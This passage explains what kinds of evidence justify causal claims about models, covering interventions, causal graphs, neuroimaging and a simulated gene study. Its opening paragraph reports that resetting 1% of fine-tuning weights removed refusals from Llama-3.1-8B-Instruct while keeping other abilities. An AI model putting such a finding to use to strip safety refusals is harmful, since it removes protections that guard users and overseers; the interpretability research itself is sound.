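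Researchers can learn more by searching for a group of parts and then intervening on the whole group. Arora and colleagues used their learned masks to look for the fine-tuning weight changes that cause Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse requests. They found that resetting 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. This is direct evidence that changing those weights changes the behaviour. It doesn't show that the other 99% play no part in refusals, or that a different 1% wouldn't work as well.

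### What would justify a causal claim

Evidence for a claim about the model should come from an intervention that matches the claim. Someone who says that a lower income would have led to rejection should run the model with a lower income and state whether the other inputs stay fixed or change as they would in real life. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a package for calculating importance scores, similarly specifies that each score measures how much predictions rely on an input under a particular scheme, such as shuffling the input or refitting the model without it, and is not a general measure of statistical dependence.

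The strongest evidence for a claim about the world comes from changing the variable itself. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) explains that the causal conclusions a study supports depend on what the experimenter controls. If the experimenter chooses which picture a person sees, and a brain signal differs between the pictures, the picture affected the signal. If the person chooses when to press a button, a signal that differs beforehand might cause the press, or a hidden common cause might produce both. A signal that helps prediction only in combination with others may just provide context, as x2 does in the noise example.

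Experiments are sometimes impossible or unethical. For example, a hospital couldn't send patients with asthma home at random to see how many die. Researchers then have to combine existing data with a causal graph, which in this example would include the severity of the illness and the treatment each patient received. The graph may be wrong, but stating it lets other people see which arrows the conclusion depends on and challenge them.

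Finding the causal graph is usually the hard part. Martin and Haufe assume that it is known and that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, an assumption they call an oversimplification in most cases. Algorithms can recover a graph from data alone only under special conditions, for example if all the relations are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed. Their method also has to fit two models for every pairing of an input with a set of other inputs, which comes to about 20 million models for 20 inputs. The method doesn't suit raw images either, because a pixel in one position can show an eye in one picture and the sky in the next.

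Attribution can still reduce the number of experiments needed by suggesting what to test first. In the simulated gene study, 40 of the 1,000 genes affected the drug response, so a laboratory that picked 50 genes at random would expect to find two of them. If a ranking put 15 of the 40 among its top 50, the laboratory would find 15 with the same number of experiments. The other 35 experiments would show which high scores came only from correlation.
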